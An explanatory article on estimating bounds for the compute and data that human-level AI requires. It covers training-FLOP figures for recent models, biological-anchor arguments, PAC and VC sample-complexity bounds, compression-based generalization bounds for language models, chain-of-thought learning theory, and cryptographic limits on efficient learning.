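# Bounds on the compute and data that human-level AI requires

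## What it means to bound the cost of human-level AI

Human-level AI is a common name for a machine that can do people's mental work about as well as they can. Researchers have asked for decades how much computation and data it would take to build one, partly because an answer would help predict when it will arrive. The forecaster Ege Erdil (2025) describes an early attempt in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at around 1e16 operations per second (a one followed by 16 zeros), extended the trend in computer hardware, and predicted human-level machines for 2029.

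Figures in the debate now range from about 1e24 to about 1e45 arithmetic operations, and they don't all measure the same thing. Some cover the training of one machine, while others include the search for its design. They also differ in whether they estimate how much computation would be enough or the minimum without which nobody could succeed.

### Counting operations and examples

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a sign, a string of digits, and an exponent that places the decimal point. Adding or multiplying two of them is one FLOP. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* describes the common 32-bit format, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Shorter formats are less precise and usually faster, so the amount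 of work in a FLOP depends somewhat on the format. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start at random values. During training, the model predicts the next token from part of a text, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. Each prediction is one training example, so a single passage yields many. According to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the largest models now use tens of trillions.

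Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the trained model. For language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out the corrections takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP.

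Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate the finished system at human speed. Once trained, the system only makes predictions, which takes two operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 would need somewhat over 1e12 FLOP/s to run at human reading speed, three or four words a second.

Most figures for newer models are outsiders' estimates, because the large companies do not publish the details. The Italian magazine Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a series of figures for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems.

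| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8e19 | Internazionale |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2.3e21 or 5e21 | Construction Physics; Internazionale |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | parameters × tokens × 6 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Internazionale; Construction Physics |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5e26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | just under 1e27 | Internazionale |

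In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The higher figure for Astra came out the following month, and *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) traces it to a *New York Times* feature of October 15. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest run and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic.

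These numbers are less certain than they look in a table. Anthropic has indicated that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI infers from that remark that training took between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, a ninefold range. Other estimates start from hardware. The database *Compute-intensive models* gives 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3, based on how long a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4e14 FLOP/s for a hundred days perform about 3.5e26 FLOP. An error of this size matters less because the compute used to train frontier models grows so fast. At the roughly fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, it increases tenfold in about 17 months.

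When Epoch AI compares the training compute of OpenAI's models, it counts the final run and leaves out the earlier experiments. It thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 by that measure, but probably more if the experiments are included. An estimate of the compute needed to develop a system for the first time, rather than to reproduce it by a known method, has to include the failed attempts.

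### What kind of limit

Under stated assumptions, a lower bound is an amount of compute or data below which human-level AI is impossible, and an upper bound is an amount that is enough, though less may also be enough. Establishing an upper bound requires one method that works and a figure for the compute or data it uses. Establishing a lower bound requires ruling out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is why computer science has so few strong lower bounds that don't depend on unproved assumptions.

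A learner can face a statistical limit (too few examples) or a computational limit (too little computing power), and more of one resource does not always make up for a lack of the other. For example, if a coin lands heads either 50 or 51 percent of the time, it takes around ten thousand tosses for the difference to reach two standard deviations, and a faster computer does not reduce that number. The standard framework for proving how many examples suffice is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Factoring illustrates a computational limit. The product of two 300-digit primes completely determines both primes, yet no known method on an ordinary computer recovers them in any practical time.

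A lower bound on examples implies a modest lower bound on computation, because a learner has to spend some computation on each example it uses. A lower bound on computation doesn't imply one on examples, because a learner may have plenty of data and still need an infeasible amount of computation to find the rule behind it. Showing that the internet contains enough text to determine some skill would therefore not show that any training run can learn it.

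Many of the strongest theorems are also worst-case results, which concern the hardest problems in a class. For example, no known method finds the shortest round trip for every possible set of cities in reasonable time, but researchers have found provably shortest routes for particular sets of tens of thousands of points. Human-level intelligence is closer to a particular case, because it means competence at a certain range of tasks in the one world we have. A proof that some problems in a much larger class are intractable doesn't show whether these tasks are among them.

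### Why a growth rate is not a number

Theorists usually state resource requirements as rates of growth. A typical result might be that learning some class of rules takes time "exponential in n", where n measures the size of the problem. Exponential growth is often prohibitive, but such a result doesn't give a FLOP count.

Suppose a problem takes c × 2^(an) operations to solve, with c and a constant. If both constants equal 1, a problem with n = 50 takes about 1e15 operations, roughly a second's work for one H100 chip at its 16-bit peak. At n = 90 it takes about 1.2e27, slightly more than the estimate for Astra's training. At n = 150 it takes about 1.4e45, close to Erdil's ceiling on the useful computation in all of evolution. Increasing n by 100 is therefore enough to turn a trivial problem into an infeasible one. The constants matter just as much. If a is 0.1 instead of 1, the problem with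 n = 90 takes 512 operations.

Slower growth in compute doesn't guarantee a low total either. A method whose number of operations grows only as the cube of n needs 1e27 operations when n is a billion.

A theorem gives a budget only once someone defines n, and there is no agreed definition for human-level intelligence. It could be the number of pixels in an image, the number of steps in a task, or the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job. The same theorem gives very different budgets depending on the definition. Results about growth also tend to hold only for large enough n, and proofs often don't establish how large that is.

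### What the existence of humans proves

Another approach starts from the fact that some physical process produced human intelligence with finite resources. If we can count those resources, the count is an upper bound on what human-level AI requires.

Erdil states the argument in its most explicit form. For any cognitive task a human brain can perform, he argues, the following should be enough to build a neural network that performs it:

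- about 1e15 FLOP/s to run it, his rough figure for the brain;
- about 1e24 FLOP to train it, which is that rate kept up for the billion seconds or so in thirty years of life;
- as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime;
- a training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes (he takes this limit from the size of the genome), which an evolutionary search could discover for much less than 1e45 FLOP.

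Let C(A) be the compute that a learning method A needs to reach human level, and let C* be the lowest C(A) among all possible methods. If the brain's method needs 1e24 FLOP, a number that is open to dispute, then C* is at most 1e24 FLOP and may be far less. Evolution was constrained by cells, limited skull size and the design of the previous generation, and its success doesn't rule out a method that needs less compute. A lower bound on C* would require an argument that no possible method can reach human level with less than a given amount of compute, and the brain's existence doesn't show that.

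The argument also doesn't bound C(A) for the methods engineers have. Erdil's conditions are jointly sufficient, but nobody can simply buy one of them, the algorithm. By his account, frontier training runs passed 1e24 FLOP in about 2023. GPT-4's training used about twenty times his lifetime figure. Writing in March 2025, he took the continued lack of superhuman systems as evidence that existing algorithms were still inferior to the brain's in many domains. This shows that the upper bound on C* is of little help to someone who lacks the right method, though it doesn't refute the bound.

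A bound also depends on where one starts counting. Evolution had already designed the newborn's brain, so the compute of one lifetime is what it takes to use a known design, while evolution's total is closer to what it takes to find one. Any FLOP figure for a brain is an estimate of the compute needed to reproduce the relevant part of its work, since brains do not perform floating-point operations. If that estimate is too low, the supposed upper bound is too low as well. The bound could also be too low because of luck, since a search that succeeded once with a given amount of compute might usually need much more.

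Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses the same starting point for a different purpose. As Epoch AI summarises it, she treats the brain as a "proof of concept" and asks how much compute it would take to match it with the machine-learning methods of 2020. In the notation above, she estimates C(A) for a particular family of methods rather than bounding it. She assigns a 10 percent probability to the case in which all her biological comparisons give estimates that are much too low.

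### Which machine counts

All of this depends on what the machine has to do, and people who use the phrase "human-level" have different machines in mind.

Erdil considers human-level AI task by task, asking what it takes to build a network that can do any given thing a human brain can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more demanding notion. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, relaying the *Financial Times*, describes it as a vague threshold where AI systems exceed human abilities across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Cotra considers transformative AI, which she defines by its effects. In Epoch AI's account, it is a model that, if many copies were run, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

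If one definition is strictly harder to meet than another, any amount of compute or data that is enough for the harder one is enough for the easier one, and any amount that is too little for the easier one is too little for the harder one. The existence proof fits Erdil's definition best, because for each task there is a brain that does it. It does not directly cover a system that exceeds people, since humans are evidence only that human performance is possible. One lifetime's compute also does not cover a system that does everything people can do, because no single person can. A surgeon and a topologist, for example, each need decades of separate training. Adding up the compute of many lifetimes would give a larger but still finite upper bound.

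Transformative AI does not correspond exactly to either. A model might transform the economy while failing at things every adult can do, and so would take less to train than full human-level AI. But a model that matched an average adult might change little if each copy were too expensive to run, so the requirement also has to include the compute needed to run it. The choice of definition may affect Cotra's figures less than one would expect. According to Epoch AI's summary, she would probably have used the same biological comparisons under somewhat different definitions.

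The choice of definition matters when judging existing systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, though Axios notes that he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. If Astra does meet the definition, its training shows, without relying on biology, that just under 1e27 FLOP is enough for the final run, provided the published estimate is right. Under a stricter definition that Astra doesn't meet, the same run gives no bound, because falling short would be evidence only about one method at one scale.

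## How many examples a learner needs

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC framework in 1984, in *A Theory of the Learnable*. He required a learner to usually be accurate and to finish in a reasonable amount of time. If we drop the time limit and allow unlimited computation, the remaining question is how many examples the learner needs to pick out a good enough rule.

### The PAC model

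Consider a learner that has to sort emails into spam and legitimate mail. The framework makes these assumptions:

- Emails arrive independently of one another from a fixed source. The learner doesn't know what mix of emails the source produces.
- One correct rule determines every email's label. The learner has a list of candidate rules, the hypothesis class H, and the correct rule is on it.
- After seeing m labelled emails, the learner chooses a candidate. Its error is the probability that it mislabels the next email from the same source.
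- The learner has to get the error down to ε or less with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source and whichever candidate is correct.

The learner only has to be "approximately" correct (ε), because some kinds of email may be too rare to turn up in the sample, and only "probably" so (δ), because the sample may happen to be unrepresentative.

If H is finite, a short argument gives a number of examples that is enough. Suppose the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all m examples, and call a candidate bad if its error is above ε. A bad candidate labels one random email correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels m independent emails correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates. The chance that even one of them survives all m examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ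 and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With 1,000 candidates, 10 percent error and 95 percent confidence, about 100 examples are enough. With a million candidates, about 170 are enough, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

### A genome-sized rule

The logarithm makes the formula usable for extremely large classes, such as all computer programs up to a certain length. There are roughly 2^L programs of L bits, so ln |H| is about 0.69 × L, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the program's length.

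The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store, so the total is 6e9 bits. Suppose some program of that length performs a task correctly. If H is the set of all programs of that length, ln |H| is about 4.2e9, and requiring 99 percent confidence adds only ln(100), or about 4.6. About 4e11 examples are then enough to reach 1 percent error. GPT-3 was trained on a similar number of tokens, 3e11, but the tokens in a passage depend on one another and the theorem requires independent examples.

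For comparison, a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes 1.6e13 bits to describe. The same calculation gives about 1e15 examples, far more than the tens of trillions of tokens that the largest models train on.

No rule can always predict the next word of a text, so it is unrealistic to assume that a correct rule for language fits every example perfectly. With noisy data, we can only require that the learner's true error exceed its error on the training examples by at most ε. The corresponding formula is m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²). The ε is squared for the same reason that it takes around ten thousand tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 50 percent of the time from one that does so 51 percent of the time. The table shows the results of both formulas at ε = 0.01 and 99 percent confidence. Its first row uses Erdil's ceiling of 100 megabytes for the brain's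 learning algorithm.

| Description of the rule | Bits | Examples if some rule fits perfectly | Examples with noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes | 8e8 | 6e10 | 3e12 |
| Genome-sized program | 6e9 | 4e11 | 2e13 |
| 1e12 parameters at 16 bits | 1.6e13 | 1e15 | 6e16 |

These numbers of examples are enough, but a learner might need fewer. The derivation counts every program as a separate way for the learner to go wrong, though huge numbers of programs compute the same thing, and it assumes the learner has no reason to prefer one program over another in advance. The numbers also assume that a correct program of the stated length exists. An adult's abilities come from a genome plus decades of experience, so a program with those abilities might be longer than the genome (or shorter, if much of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence).

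These guarantees also apply only to inputs from the same source as the examples. If emergencies make up one in a thousand of a driver's situations, a program could get every emergency wrong and still have an error rate of 0.1 percent. If the driver moved to a country with different roads, the 1 percent guarantee would no longer hold.

### VC dimension and the matching lower bound

Some classes have infinitely many members. One example is the class of rules that mark an email as spam if more than a fraction t of its letters are capitals, where t can be any number between 0 and 1. For such classes, the VC dimension replaces ln |H|. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed the idea around 1970.

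A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For the capital-letters rule it is 1. A single email can get either label, depending on the threshold, but with two emails, no threshold can mark the one with fewer capitals as spam and the one with more as legitimate. For straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side, the VC dimension is 3.

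*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives the standard result. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is bounded above and below by constant multiples of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. If d is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough in general, a result related to the no-free-lunch theorems about search.

The lower bound comes from a worst case built on d inputs that the class shatters. One input turns up almost all the time, and the other d − 1 equally share a total probability of 4ε, with labels set by coin flips. After m examples, a learner has seen at most about 4εm of the rare inputs. If that is less than half of them, the unseen ones have a combined probability of at least 2ε. The learner can only guess their labels and on average gets half of them wrong, for an average error of at least ε. To get below that error, it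 needs at least about (d − 1)/(8ε) examples.

The class of all programs up to the genome's size of 6e9 bits includes programs that are little more than lookup tables with nearly 6e9 arbitrary entries, so its VC dimension is not far below 6e9. This argument therefore gives a minimum of roughly 7e10 examples at 1 percent error for the class as a whole, which is within a factor of six of the 4e11 that are enough.

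But this is a worst-case result, for a learner that must be able to learn any program in the class, including a table of random bits. A learner that starts with a better-chosen class, or with a good idea of which programs are likely, can succeed with far fewer examples, so the VC minimum is not a lower bound on the number of examples human-level AI needs.

### Why the bounds fail for large networks

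The formulas give useless answers when applied directly to modern networks. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 2.8e12 bits at 16 bits each. With 3e11 training tokens, treated as independent, the noisy-data formula limits the difference between training error and true error to about 180 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the limit holds for any model.

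A 2017 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made it hard to believe that real networks are less flexible than their parameter counts suggest. They trained standard image-recognition networks on the 50,000 training images of a common benchmark, but with random labels, so that a picture of a frog might be marked "truck". The networks still learned to reproduce the labels. Since the labels were random, nothing the networks learned from them could help with new images. Yet with the true labels, the same kinds of network, trained in the same way, classified most new images correctly.

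If a class of rules can fit any labels on its training set, its VC dimension is in effect at least as large as that set, and the VC bound allows an error of 100 percent. The bound depends only on the class and the number of examples, so it is the same for the network that learned to recognise frogs and the one that memorised noise. Any explanation of the difference between them has to involve the data and which of the many fitting rules the training procedure tends to find.

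Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that two parameter settings can fit the training data equally well even though only one labels new data correctly. A useful theory has to account for a learner's preference for settings that label new data correctly, which is its inductive bias.

### Bounds based on compression

One repair changes a single step of the derivation for finite classes. There, every candidate gets an equal share, δ/|H|, of the allowed probability of failure. Nothing requires equal shares. Before seeing any data, we can assign each candidate h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and give it the share P(h) × δ. The noisy-data bound for h then becomes

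true error − training error ≤ Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where Δ is the range of possible values of the error. The size of the class no longer appears. A candidate with a high weight gets a tight bound even if it belongs to an enormous class.

A natural choice is to give more weight to candidates with short descriptions, by setting P(h) to about 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of h in bits. The length of the shortest possible description is called the Kolmogorov complexity, and no algorithm can compute it in general. The length of any actual compressed file can be used instead, because it is an upper bound on the shortest length. A network that fits its training data and compresses to a small file therefore has a guarantee about its error on new examples, however many parameters it has. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed much, because random labels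 are themselves incompressible.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a learner that produces a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule. The penalty depends on how far that distribution has moved from the one chosen in advance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with an early success in 2017, a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network with randomly drawn parameters that classified handwritten digits.

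Language models needed further adjustments. Their error is usually measured in bits per token, as the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens scores 15.62 bits, so a useful bound must be below that. The error has no upper limit, because the model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues made Δ finite by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into every prediction. They also treated whole documents as the independent examples, since tokens within a document are not independent.

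The remaining problem was the model's size. To shrink the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, they started from random weights that a short seed can reproduce, then trained only a small set of numbers that determined all the changes to those weights. The resulting bound was 12.12 bits, the first non-vacuous one for a language model. But compression made the model much worse. It scored 10.53 bits on new text and often wrote ungrammatical sentences, while an ordinary version scored 4.35 bits. The ordinary version's bound was vacuous, at 70.76 bits.

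Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count each token as a data point. Their method uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. A dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens then provides that many data points, and much milder compression is enough. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounding each parameter to two bits after training was sufficient. At that precision, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.4e11 bits, or one bit for every eight or nine tokens.

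*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its penalty on the internal features a model uses instead of on its parameter count. Its bounds for GPT-2 are only slightly better than guessing, and they become vacuous when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000.

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, compressed during training | 12.12 | 15.62 | Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 |
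| GPT-2 small, rounded after training | 7.61 | 15.62 | Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 |
| LLaMA2-7B, two bits per parameter | 4.28 | 14.97 | Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 |
| LLaMA2-70B, two bits per parameter | 6.39 | 14.97 | Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-2 small, feature-based | 14.84 | 15.62 | *Sparse Semantic Dimension* |
| Gemma-2B, feature-based | 13.60 | 17.97 | *Sparse Semantic Dimension* |

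The rows don't all bound the same quantity. The 2024 bounds cover fresh draws of the next token in contexts that occur in the dataset, not in new contexts. They also hold for the rounded models, but not necessarily for the originals. Still, simple word statistics can't explain them. The same researchers' best bound for models that only count which tokens follow which was 10.5 bits, against 7.6 for GPT-2.

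The 70-billion-parameter model has a worse bound than the 7-billion one because its file is larger while the data stay the same. In practice, developers usually increase the data along with the model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies that case, using about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended on the basis of fitted scaling laws. In a typical example, the paper's bound limits the gap between training and true loss to about 1.8 nats per token (2.6 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing gives a loss of about 11. On the Pythia family of open models, the bound improved as the models grew.

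So researchers can now use theory to certify that some large models have learned more than their training data. The theory is much less helpful for predicting how much data a future model will need, because the size of the compressed file is known only once the model exists. A low loss on the next token is also not the same as competence, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't directly limit how bad a model's generated text might be.

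### Learning from reasoning steps

Classical PAC theory treats an answer as a single prediction, but language models often write a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps, before they answer. If each step can introduce an error, longer reasoning might require more examples.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. A generator is a rule that takes a string of tokens and produces the next one. Starting from a question, it runs T times, each time adding its output to the string, and the last token is the answer. The learner knows a class of generators that includes the correct one. It sees either complete traces, with every intermediate token, or only questions and final answers.

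If the class is finite, the length of the reasoning makes no difference in either case. Each generator produces exactly one mapping from questions to answers, so there can't be more mappings than generators, and the earlier counting argument applies unchanged. For a genome-sized generator, about 4e11 final answers would be enough whether it reasons for ten steps or ten million. (Finding a generator that fits those answers may be a far harder computation.)

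The bounds are different when we know only the class's VC dimension d. With final answers alone, Joshi and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to T × d is enough, and that some classes need that many. With complete traces, their bound grows only logarithmically with T.

An example from Hanneke and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. Each generator contains a secret infinite sequence of zeros and ones. It outputs the next bit if its input is the beginning of that sequence, and 0 otherwise. This class has a VC dimension of only 1. Suppose the secret sequence starts with T zeros, and the questions are strings of one zero, two zeros, and so on up to T zeros. After T steps, the final answers to these questions are T different bits of the secret sequence, each of which could be 0 or 1. A learner that sees only final answers gets only one of these bits per question,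 while the complete trace for the longest question contains all T.

Several results in 2026 settled how much traces help:

- Hanneke and colleagues proved that, with complete traces, the number of examples need not depend on T at all, though their bound includes another factor that can be exponentially large in d. With final answers only, they showed that almost any rate of growth between constant and proportional to T occurs for some class.
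- Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed the extra factor. Learning to reproduce the entire trace takes no more examples, up to a constant, than learning to predict one token, even though a single wrong token counts as failure. Li's method has to consider every trace that any generator in the class could produce, which makes it impractical.
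- Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same rate for two-token alphabets with a simple method. It trains several generators on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. For a million steps and 99 percent confidence, 28 generators are enough. With larger vocabularies, the method may need more examples by a factor of up to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

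The majority vote matters because any one generator that fits the data may make an error somewhere in a long trace. Different generators tend to make errors in different places, so most of them are right at each step. Li showed that the number of examples needed with a single generator must, in the worst case, depend to some extent on the logarithm of T.

On one artificial problem simulated in *CoT Information* (2025), seeing the intermediate steps reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The theory implies that the benefit varies from problem to problem. For a finite class, the number of extra examples needed when a learner sees only final answers is bounded, because the VC dimension of the question-to-answer mappings never exceeds the length of the generator's description in bits.

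These theorems count whole traces as examples, so the amount of text still grows with T even when the number of examples doesn't. A thousand traces of a million tokens each, for instance, add up to a billion tokens. The theorems also assume a deterministic generator with one correct output at each step, whereas language models sample tokens from a distribution. For random generators, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that learning M steps to accuracy ε takes no more examples than learning one step to accuracy ε/M. If the number of examples needed for one step is inversely proportional to the error, this upper bound is M times the number needed to learn one step to accuracy ε. The true requirement may be lower.

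### What a lower bound would require

All the numbers of examples given so far as sufficient assume that the rule to be learned belongs to a particular class, and those given as necessary assume that it is the hardest rule in that class to learn. A lower bound for human-level AI itself would require knowing the minimum information that any such system must acquire from its examples, K bits, and the maximum that a single example can provide, I bits. The system would then need at least K/I examples.

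A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so a learner that gets its information only from such labels needs at least 6e9 of them to identify one of 2^(6e9) equally likely rules exactly. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 15.6 bits, which would lower the minimum to about 4e8 tokens.

Real tokens provide much less, because text is largely predictable. To estimate how much information the Pythia models absorbed, Finzi and colleagues took the loss on each new training token, subtracted the finished model's loss on the same token, and added up the differences. Their fitted curve gives at most about 6e10 bits for a model with 1e10 parameters, or about 0.3 bits per token over 2e11 training tokens. This estimate can't serve as I, because it describes one training method on one dataset, and a better learner might get more out of the same text.

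K is even harder to determine. Any working program gives an upper bound on the information required, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists. Many different systems would also count as human-level, and K is the minimum over all of them. K includes only what the system must learn from data, so it excludes any knowledge that designers build in. Nobody has proved that designers couldn't supply all but a million bits, in which case the same division would give a minimum of about 64,000 tokens.

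## When learning is too expensive to compute

The theorem that about 4e11 examples are enough to learn a genome-sized program doesn't give a way to find a program that fits them. The number of candidate programs has 1.8 billion digits, so a learner can't feasibly try them one by one. It needs a faster method. Such methods exist for some classes of rules, but there is good evidence that none exists for others.

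### Parity rules

Parity rules are a standard test case. Each rule is defined by a secret set of positions in a string of n bits. The label of a string is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1s, and 0 otherwise. If n is 3 and the secret set is {1, 3}, the label of 110 is 1, because its first bit is 1 and its third bit is 0.

Each example is an equation about the secret set. Let s1 be 1 if position 1 is in the set and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for s2 and s3. Using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, three examples give:

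- 110 has the label 1, so s1 + s2 = 1.
- 010 has the label 0, so s2 = 0.
- 011 has the label 1, so s2 + s3 = 1.

The only solution is s1 = 1, s2 = 0, s3 = 1, which is the secret set. In general, n examples determine the set as long as no equation is a combination of the others. If the strings are random, n + 10 examples suffice more than 99.9 percent of the time. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together to remove unknowns, finds the answer in about n³ steps. For n = 1,000 that is around 1e9 steps, which a computer can do in less than a second, even though there are about 1e301 possible sets.

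### Learning from averages

Many learning methods only estimate averages, such as how often a word appears in spam, and never use individual examples in this exact way. Michael Kearns described such methods precisely in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1993). In his model, the learner can't see examples. It names a quantity that depends on one input and its label, and receives the average of that quantity over the whole source, accurate to within a tolerance τ. In practice, estimating such an average takes roughly 1/τ² examples.

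Kearns proved that no learner of this kind can find parity rules efficiently. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings. So a guess that gets 99 of 100 positions right fits the data no better than a random guess, and the learner can't tell that it is getting close.

For any query, at most 1/τ² parity rules, out of 2^n, would give an average that differs by more than τ from the average for coin-flip labels. For all the other rules, the coin-flip average is an accurate enough answer. If the learner keeps receiving that answer, each query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, so the learner needs about τ² × 2^n queries. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of the 1.3e30 candidates, and the learner needs more than 1e24 queries. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem with about 110 examples and a million steps.

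This matters for AI because neural network training is close to Kearns's model. At each step, the training algorithm computes how each example in a batch would change the parameters, then applies the average change. The result about parity carries over to training with large batches and limited precision, but not to every form of training. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *On the Universality of Deep Learning* (2020) that a specially constructed network, trained on one example at a time with enough precision, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Ordinary networks still fail on large parity rules.

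Parity rules with small secret sets are much easier. If the set has three of 100 positions, a learner can check all 161,700 candidates. Boaz Barak and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary networks learn such rules in close to the minimum number of steps for methods based on averages. So parity is a serious obstacle only if the tasks that matter contain rules that combine many inputs at once and give no partial credit.

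### What noise does

Kearns introduced his model to deal with errors in the data. If a random 10 percent of labels are wrong, the averages change in a predictable way, and a learner can correct for it. Gaussian elimination doesn't allow this correction, because adding equations together also adds their errors. At that error rate, the sum of 50 equations is correct only about 50.0007 percent of the time, which is almost no better than guessing.

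The number of examples that determine the rule hardly changes. For n = 1,000, about 4,000 noisy examples almost certainly identify the secret set, because it agrees with about 90 percent of the labels and no other set is likely to agree with even 80 percent. Finding that set is the difficult part. One method is to draw n fresh examples, hope that all their labels are correct, and run Gaussian elimination. For n = 100, all the labels are correct about once in 38,000 attempts, so a laptop can do it. For n = 1,000, this happens about once in 6e45 attempts. Even at one operation per attempt, that exceeds Erdil's ceiling of 1e45 FLOP for the useful computation in all of evolution.

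Faster methods exist, but their running time still grows almost exponentially. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a method in 2000 whose running time has an exponent proportional to n/log n instead of n. Nobody has found a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n, or proved that none exists. Cryptographers are confident enough in the problem's difficulty to base encryption schemes on it.

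### Rules hidden by encryption

Kearns and Valiant made the connection with encryption explicit in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

Suppose a learner has to predict one hidden bit from an encrypted message. A short program containing the private key predicts it perfectly. If the program and key take up 1e5 bits, about seven million examples are enough for 1 percent error, according to the formula for finite classes. Anyone can produce those examples by choosing random messages and encrypting them with the public key. If an efficient learner could use them to predict the hidden bit even slightly better than chance, an eavesdropper could break the encryption by training that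 learner and using it on intercepted messages.

Decryption normally takes a long calculation. Kearns and Valiant added intermediate results from that calculation to each input, so that a very simple rule could finish the decryption. An eavesdropper could compute all of these results without the private key. This let them prove hardness for fairly simple classes of rules, including logical formulas, machines that read a string one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and simplified neural networks with a fixed number of layers. The proof applies whatever kind of program the learner produces, because any program that predicts the bit would break the encryption.

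All this assumes that at least one of three problems is hard: breaking the RSA encryption system, factoring certain products of two large primes, or recognising perfect squares in a type of modular arithmetic. The problem must be hard in typical cases, because encryption is useless if only a few unusual keys are secure. Decades of failed attempts to solve these problems efficiently support the assumptions for ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve all three, so the argument needs a different kind of encryption if the learner has one.

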